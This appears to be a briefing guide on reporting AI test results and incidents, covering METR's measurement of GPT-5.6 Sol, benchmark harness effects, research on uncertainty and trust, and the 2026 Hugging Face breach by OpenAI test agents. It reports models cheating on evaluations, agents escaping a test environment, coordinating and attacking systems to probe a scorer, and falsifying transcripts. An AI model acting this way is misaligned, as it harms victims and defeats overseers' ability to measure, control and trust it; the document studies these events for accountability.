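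Headlines about these tests can omit or change important details. The Decoder's headline, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, is accurate, but there were only two simulations. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the institute's post on the test does not use the word. The post calls the model "a step up" at a time when cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly.

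### How a scoring rule becomes a headline

METR tries to measure a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not mean the model can run for ten hours.

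GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts, and its choice greatly affected the model's result.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
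| Discarded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

A simpler example shows how the scoring rule changes the result. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the testers discard the three tasks it cheated on. The effect on GPT-5.6 Sol was much larger because METR has few long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of them.

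Using METR's data, a newspaper could report that OpenAI's model handles about a day and a half of work or nearly seven weeks, depending on whether it picked the lowest or the highest figure. The lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. With the highest, the newspaper could report a huge leap in AI capability.

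Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without one. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets an answer past the checks, including cases where it may not be able to do the work.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. An accurate headline would be that METR could not measure the model reliably because the model cheated so often. Transformer's headline does this, and the cheating it reports is a worrying finding in its own right. If a summary has to include a number, it can put the range first. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a horizon "between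 75m and 350m" and then the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes.

### One model with two scores

The software around a model can change its score as much as the scoring rule can. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, its maker, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in two software set-ups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

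The set-ups differed mainly in what the model could remember. In the standard one, used for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it saved. The other used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. These features mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's features, well above its best score without them.

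OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the 99.9% in its opening announcement. The figure then spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison in its own launch coverage. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its higher figure. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published before Astra's release, argued that the standard set-up had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. TNW notes that any software developer can use the same features, so 99.9% is a fair account of what the model can do with them. Buntz (2026) reported both results in a headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom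 adapter*.

Officials should compare scores from the same set-up to see whether models are improving, but look at the best set-up available to judge how much harm a model could do, because a capable attacker would use it. The AI Security Institute sets a different token limit for each purpose. It allows 2.5 million per task when it tracks progress over time, which it acknowledges understates what models can do, and 100 million in its simulated networks.

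Developers can also revise their figures, so a summary should include the date on which the writer took a figure from a developer's page. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers found that the system card did not give the number of questions in that test, so nobody outside OpenAI could calculate an interval for either figure.

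### Threshold labels and "cannot rule out"

Developers often sort capabilities into levels. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a "Critical" one could open up new routes. These labels help officials connect a technical result to an action, because a model that crosses a threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards.

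Labels can also exaggerate small differences. If a developer set a threshold at a 50% success rate on The Last Ones, the April version of Mythos Preview would fall below it and the May version above it, even though ten attempts with each are barely enough to distinguish them. Labels also describe what a model can do, not how much risk remains after safeguards. A "High" model that refuses dangerous requests and is well monitored may be safer than a weaker model with no protection.

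Developers do not always precisely define the levels they assign to models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) noted that Anthropic had yet to specify which capabilities would put a model at its next safety level, and that xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response. Definitions also change, so a summary that uses a label should explain what it meant at the time, who applied it and on what evidence. METR, for instance, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, but it could not base this judgement on a reliable time horizon of its own.

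Developers sometimes apply a label as a precaution because they "cannot rule out" a capability, as Anthropic did with its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. This claim is much weaker than showing that the capability exists. A single verified success shows that a model can do a task under the test conditions. "Cannot rule out" means only that the evidence is too weak to exclude the capability, which can be true even if the model has failed every time. If it failed all ten of ten attempts, the Wilson interval for its success rate would still run from 0% to 28%. After 100 failures, the upper limit would be about 4%.

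Readers can also misread such statements as reassurance. The AI Security Institute wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably" attack hardened networks. The institute had not tested any such networks, so it had no evidence that the model was unable to attack them.

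A writer who uses "cannot rule out" should add what the testers tried, what happened and what result would have ruled the capability out. It also helps to say whether the developer could rule out the capability for the previous model. If so, something has changed, and the official has more reason to be concerned.

### Whether stating uncertainty reduces trust

Writers may leave out a range because they fear it will make them look unsure of their work. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people that tested this. In the first, one group read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure "could be somewhat higher or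 lower".

Across the four experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations. This means that about 56% of people who saw no range trusted the number more than the average person who saw one, where 50% would mean no effect. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source (0.03 standard deviations). The vague statement lowered trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations in the number and 0.21 in the source. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since readers have learned that it is less exact than it looked.

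Van der Bles and colleagues then tried a range in a real BBC News article about unemployment. Among 1,531 readers, the range made the figure seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians who produced it. Adding the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as less certain, either in the online experiments or on the BBC site.

A study of Covid-19 statistics had similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries. Giving a range around a number lowered the number's perceived trustworthiness by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on the source's. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered the number's by 0.26 points and the source's by 0.12. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the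 UK, a range had no significant effect on the perceived trustworthiness of the number or the source, even when the number was a forecast.

Reviews of the wider research also find that communicating uncertainty does little harm to trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of the studies showed none individually. The media site Reporterzy.info notes that 27 of the 28 used fictitious texts, so readers had little at stake. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations. Reporting disagreement among experts or imprecise measurements did not harm credibility, but made attitudes slightly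 less favourable, by 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations respectively.

These averages can hide differences between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) propose in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that stating uncertainty reduces trust more among readers whose beliefs the evidence supports. An official who already fears AI might therefore lose more trust on seeing an interval around an alarming result than a sceptic would. However, in an experiment on migration figures, Van der Bles and colleagues found that people for and against immigration responded to uncertainty in the same way.

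A reader can trust a range and still ignore how wide it is. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of a range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. This resembles the variance neglect found among officials. A writer should therefore explain what a range implies. A legislator may not know what to make of "11% to 60%" but is unlikely to misunderstand "too few attempts to tell whether the new version is better". *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* suggests that people may prefer narrow ranges to wide ones, so a writer might be tempted to make a small test look more precise than it was.

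Most of this research involved members of the public, but Lammers, Puimège and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Uncertainty*, used eye-tracking to study how civil servants read information for a purchasing decision. Numerical uncertainty made the civil servants concentrate more on unknowns that nobody could quantify, although the researchers had expected it to distract them. It also affected their decisions but not their confidence. If this holds for AI, an interval should not distract officials from a warning that the test had no defenders.

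Leaving out uncertainty may also reduce trust later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial about Covid-19 vaccines, concluded that an unjustifiably certain announcement can help at first but do damage in the long run. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people, found that the long-term benefits of communicating uncertainty can outweigh the short-term drawbacks.

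AI evaluations go out of date quickly, so a briefing that omits their caveats can soon damage trust in its source. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The Institute added that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in the simulation. A month later a newer version of the model completed it. An official whose briefing had said only that the model "cannot attack industrial systems" would have had good reason to doubt the next briefing.

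## Reporting an AI incident

AI incidents are unplanned, unlike capability evaluations, where testers can decide in advance what to measure. The first account of an incident often appears while engineers are still tracing what happened, and politicians may want answers before anyone has them. The writer has to give readers enough to act on without presenting guesses as facts.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and data. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. Over the next six weeks, Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published accounts of the incident. Readers can compare them to see how the story changed as people learned more.

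### What a report should contain

A usable report covers the seven points in the table. The right-hand column applies them to this case, using Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the outside researchers' report, and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| What to state | In the Hugging Face case, as of 26 August |
|---|---|
| What happened | AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July |
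| What is confirmed or inferred | Both companies confirm the intrusion; researchers inferred the agents' motives from records of their reasoning |
| Harm done | Agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories; Hugging Face found no tampering with public models |
| Test or ordinary use | An internal test with reduced safeguards, mostly of a model that OpenAI did not intend to release |
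| Who has checked the account | The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings; METR and Redwood staff studied the agents' behaviour |
| What is still unknown | How well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked, which the METR and Redwood staff did not examine |
| When affected parties knew | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself; OpenAI told it on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible |

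Separating confirmed facts from inferences takes careful wording. Hugging Face wrote that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, that it had verified its published software as clean, and that it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. An official could tell from this which danger the company had looked for and not found, which it had ruled out, and which it was still investigating.

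Readers can misjudge an incident if they do not know whether the system was being tested or in use. Some will dismiss a test incident as artificial, although Hugging Face's servers were real. Others will assume that any ChatGPT customer could do the same, although OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have.

Policymakers reading an incident report need to know which controls failed and whether anyone has fixed them. The report does not need to explain how the attack worked, and a detailed explanation could help someone repeat it.

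A short summary could read: "During an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 and copied some private data. Both companies confirm this. Outside researchers, working from OpenAI's records, estimate that about 700 agents took part, but they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response."

### How the case became public

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, three days after the main intrusion. It reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, but suggested it might have been either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available one without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, but Hugging Face had nothing to retract because it had presented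 the question as open.

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that staff connected the agents to the attack when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials they had found and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

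OpenAI (2026) called its first statement preliminary. The company said that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test, but that later turned out to be at best part of the explanation. It also described the more capable of the models involved as "pre-release", which could suggest the model was about to go on sale. A week later, OpenAI explained in a dated update that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

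The first statement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true, but a reader would probably have concluded that the company noticed quickly. The technical report of 26 August disclosed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity in the same kind of test, and the responders on duty advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and added protections, then resumed testing on 7 July. The agents got out again the next day. OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and Axios reported the missed signs under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

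Changes like these do not mean the early statements should have been delayed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that a dated correction preserves a record of what an organisation knew and when, and that the real failure would be to change a claim silently. An aide who briefs a legislator on an incident should likewise date each version of the briefing and mark what changed since the last.

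### What the company and the outsiders established

OpenAI's technical report covers the events from May onwards, the damage, the company's response and its planned repairs. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), deals almost entirely with what the agents did and why between 7 and 13 July. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

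The outside researchers also corrected the account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the test answers, but they believed an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still gives the search for solutions as a main reason, but it too describes agents that kept attacking for days after they had the answer. It adds that OpenAI's actual scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing.

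Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omitted the company's instructions to the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap when they found that the instructions had clearly limited the agents to one approved way of solving each task. Without this detail, a reader could think the agents had merely followed a vague order too literally.

OpenAI set many of the terms of the outside investigation. It chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report, except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. It also added one of the seven agreed questions. The researchers spent six days at the company, took no payment and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit to analyse the data. They could not run the main model themselves. They marked some of OpenAI's removals in the report, such as one about how it had trained that model, and said it had removed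 nothing else important to their conclusions.

The records were also flawed, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found several of its errors, expected there were more, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A check of 100 randomly chosen messages was more reassuring. They tried to trace each one to its author and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

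The company's report and the outside one do not confirm each other independently, because the outside researchers used OpenAI's data and OpenAI's report drew on their work. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. An official can be most confident about the intrusion itself, because Hugging Face reconstructed it from more than 17,000 events in its own logs. The account of the agents' motives depends on OpenAI's records, but outsiders have examined those. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its public products would have caught the attack, but this claim is supported only by the company's word.

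According to The Decoder, METR wants later investigations to go further, with outside researchers able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. It also thinks narrower early inquiries would be useful because they could give the public basic facts sooner.

### What Congress did with the reports

Members of Congress began asking questions before the full reports appeared. *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) records a request on 3 August from a Republican and a Democrat, who wanted to know why OpenAI had not identified the activity sooner. A week later, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. OpenAI replied on 31 August, pointing largely to material it had already published.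 Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the agents' logs.

Two senators wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. One of them, Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation by the subcommittee he chairs. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The outside researchers' assurance about redactions does not address his complaint, because it covers only their own report.

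Blumenthal (2026), the other senator and a Democrat, focused on what the reports left out. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and suggested that the company had known by June. He asked when the company found out and whether it had refused the outside investigators any data, and he requested a list of every similar incident. These are good questions, and most correspond to gaps in the table above.

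His letter also shows how a finding can lose a qualification on its way to a policymaker. Blumenthal wrote that the agents were concerned about being caught and had coordinated to avoid detection. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wanted to tamper with their records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Someone who read only the letter would probably picture agents hiding from OpenAI's staff, a more alarming kind of deception for which the evidence is weaker.

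It is hard to say how much the incident reports prompted these letters. The day before the senators wrote, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, issuing a widely shared warning about the whole industry. Hawley's letter also cited other researchers' estimates of the chance that AI would kill everyone.

### Other companies and the effect of delay

Other incidents in 2026 became public in different ways. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Google confirmed an incident after journalists had reported it, and Meta gave its own account. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had met the standard of transparency in his original request.

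An official learns little about a company's honesty when the company confirms an incident after press coverage, because a denial would have been risky. An unprompted announcement is better evidence. But Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, so it does not show whether Anthropic would have searched its records or made an announcement without that example.

The slowest of these disclosures concerned an OpenAI system that accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later and 84 days after the access. The company admitted the episode to a parliamentary hearing.

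Such a delay has two parts, which affect trust differently. The time a company takes to notice an incident is some evidence of its competence, while the time it then takes to disclose the incident is more a sign of its honesty. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was slow to recognise what its agents were doing, but told the victim within about a day of making the connection. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow at both stages.

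Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer is forthcoming and a 20% chance that it is evasive. Suppose also that forthcoming developers take more than a month to tell a victim in one case in ten, and evasive developers in six cases in ten. If the developer takes that long, the official should lower the chance that it is forthcoming to 40%. Its next report of "no incidents" will also be less reassuring. The delay is weaker evidence against the developer if it can show that it needed the time to work out whose system its agents had entered. If forthcoming developers take more than a month in four such cases out of ten, and evasive developers still do in six, the chance that this developer is forthcoming is 73%.

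Developers can tell affected parties about an incident as soon as they have a credible suspicion, publish the confirmed facts soon afterwards and leave explanations for a later report. Victims can use an early warning even if it is incomplete. Someone whose data may be exposed, for example, can change passwords without knowing the attacker's motive. There are good reasons to check facts before publishing them and to keep the first public statement short. A company that names the wrong culprit can damage an innocent firm, and one that describes a security flaw before anyone has repaired it can help attackers. If a company issues several confident corrections early on, readers may also doubt the final version.

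### Warnings and events in the Engagious tests

A concrete incident may persuade people who are unmoved by an expert's warning. Engagious, a US research firm, ran dial tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a message.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect":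 risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified.

One explanation is that conservatives distrusted the three men, perhaps because each had a business interest in AI. Another is that an event is better evidence than an opinion, whoever reports it. In Washington that September, Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated his warning with liberal non-profits, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. By contrast, the Hugging Face breach is harder to dismiss in this way because both the victim and the company responsible confirm it.

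The tests cannot show which explanation is right or how large the effect was. The focus groups were small, Engagious's summary gives no dial scores, and nobody assigned people to the scripts at random. The second script also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The news about AI had also changed between the rounds. Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules, and it called the rival script the "opposition", so it had some interest in finding that its revision worked.

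A better test would give several hundred people the same script and randomly vary one passage, so that some read the executives' warnings, some the incident, some both and some neither. Participants should also estimate how often such incidents happen, since Engagious measured only whether the story persuaded its listeners.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed measures, including a duty on AI companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This finding depends less on the change of script.

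### Legal duties to report

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who raise concerns (CalMatters, 2025).

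The law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, told Mission Local that this was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions help explain the gap. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds of critical incident. Two require death or injury, one from a loss of control and the other from someone gaining access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which an analysis by the California Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this increases catastrophic risk. A summary by the law firm O’Melveny leaves out that last condition, so someone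 who relied on it could easily think the law covered the attack.

Even with a wider definition, the reporting deadline would depend on when a company "discovers" an incident. If OpenAI's 15 days had started on 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, it would have had until 4 August. If they had started with the alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If the reporting period starts when a company understands an incident, the company has little reason to investigate early signs quickly.

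The public will learn little from individual reports, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but must consider trade secrets and security first. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without company names (Goodwin, 2025). Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more candidly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what they reported.

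California may soon go further. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released proposals to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a third in Illinois, which also covers incident reporting. Congress has not passed a similar law.

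In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for disrupted infrastructure. It is less clear how far this duty applies to research prototypes that the developer never put on the market. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

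### How vivid cases distort estimates of frequency

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named this the availability heuristic in 1973, asked people whether the letter K is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most wrongly chose the first, apparently because words that begin with K are easier to think of. An official who has heard how hundreds of AI agents attacked a company together will not easily forget it, and may come to think such attacks are common.

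The figure of 700 agents gives a very different impression depending on the total it is compared with. It is 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised message board. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, and 700 would be only 3.5% if there were 20,000. The first percentage is more useful for predicting what agents do once they can communicate freely, and the second for estimating how often an agent in such a test ends up in an attack. Neither percentage applies to the models in ordinary use, which have more safeguards and seldom face tasks that may be impossible.

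A count of incidents doesn't show how often they happen unless the number of tests is also known. Newsom's recommendations followed what Random Lengths News called "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their test environments. Dozens would be alarming among a few hundred tests, but much less so among a million. The count will also rise if developers search their records more thoroughly, as OpenAI did after July, or if a new law widens the definition of an incident. Even when the number of tests is known, a single case leaves the rate very uncertain. One escape in 1,000 comparable tests would be consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 180.

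Conversely, people who treat the Hugging Face attack as a freak event may underestimate how often less dramatic failures happen. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe. Both statements can be true, and an official would need the number of smaller incidents to interpret either.

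A briefer who uses a vivid case should say how many tests or users it came from, or say that nobody outside the company knows. Developers could supply most of the missing information by reporting how many tests they ran, what share of the records they searched, and how many escapes they found at each severity level. California's annual summary will give only a partial count unless the state also asks for those figures.

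## Choosing who presents the evidence and which risk comes first

A briefer who has an accurate summary of a test or an incident still has to decide who should present it and which risk to mention first. A university virologist, a retired general or the AI's developer could each present a finding about biological misuse, and any of them could open with terrorism, children's safety or the survival of humanity. The aspect a message puts first is its *frame*. Campaigners have strong opinions about who should present and which frame to use, but most experiments on these choices tested the public, so the results may not hold for policymakers.

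### How Americans rate AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists, even though AI scientists seem the obvious people to present evidence about AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir et al., 2025) compared views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using national surveys of about 1,500 to 1,700 US adults each. Participants rated 13 statements from 1 to 5, covering whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, and whether their field corrects its mistakes and benefits people. The table gives some of the average ratings, and higher numbers are always more favourable.

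| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.50 | 3.87 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

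Americans rated AI scientists 0.26 points below scientists in general on competence, but 0.59 points below them on trustworthiness. They seem to doubt AI scientists' motives more than their knowledge. If so, clearly stating who pays a presenter may help more than listing extra qualifications.

The lowest score in the table is harder to interpret. People who think AI scientists cause unintended consequences may distrust everything those scientists say, or they may find the scientists' warnings especially believable because they sound like admissions. Some participants may also have pictured engineers at AI companies, in which case a university researcher who tests the companies' products might get better ratings.

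Liberals and conservatives differed much less in their ratings of AI scientists than of climate scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher overall than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher in 2025. A briefer on climate change may need a conservative scientist to reach a conservative legislator. In early 2025 a briefer on AI had less need to match the presenter's politics to the audience's, although this may have changed now that AI is an election issue. Ratings of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even though use of AI grew.

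### Changing only the messenger

A survey shows whom people say they trust, but not whether the source changes how much the same evidence persuades them. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, and others read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read neither text.

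Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the control group averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. With so many comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

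With roughly 430 people reading each version, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a messenger effect as small as about 0.2 standard deviations. But the two messengers were less different than they seem, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers could credit the scientists either way. Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, compared Oppenheimer with Pravda, which almost none of their students trusted. Replacing a messenger that the audience strongly distrusts could still help a great deal, even if swapping one fairly credible messenger for another may achieve little.

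Opinions on policy again changed less than beliefs about facts. The unfavourable text lowered people's rating of AI's environmental effect by 29 points overall, but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment with a wider range of sources. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post from the social network Weibo about an AI risk. Zhang classed the risks as visible or invisible. The post came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science influencer. Participants reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading, and rated how credible the information was.

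Zhang's published dataset includes the answers but no analysis of them. The design is useful because it includes AI companies and governments, which policymakers hear from regularly. However, only about 106 people saw each source, so a comparison of two sources would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The average effect of source credibility in earlier research is about that size, and the experiment could easily miss a smaller effect.

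### Testimony and demonstration

A presenter can ask an audience to accept a conclusion because experts hold it (testimony) or explain how the experts reached it (demonstration). Kim (2025) compared the two in an experiment with 1,435 people for a doctoral dissertation at the University of Missouri, *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*. The experiment was about climate change, not AI.

Participants read an article predicting that Miami Beach could flood almost daily by the end of the century. One version quoted several scientists, named bodies such as NASA and stressed that experts agree. The other explained why water expands as it warms, how tide gauges and satellites measure sea level, and how computer models turn the measurements into forecasts. A control group read about Nobel Prize winners.

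Together, the two versions raised agreement with the prediction by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale compared with the control article. Demonstration raised it by 0.20 points (about 0.13 standard deviations) more than testimony. This small advantage was largest, at 0.31 points, among people with low trust in scientists, who are the hardest to persuade. It was 0.15 points among those with average trust and disappeared among those with high trust.

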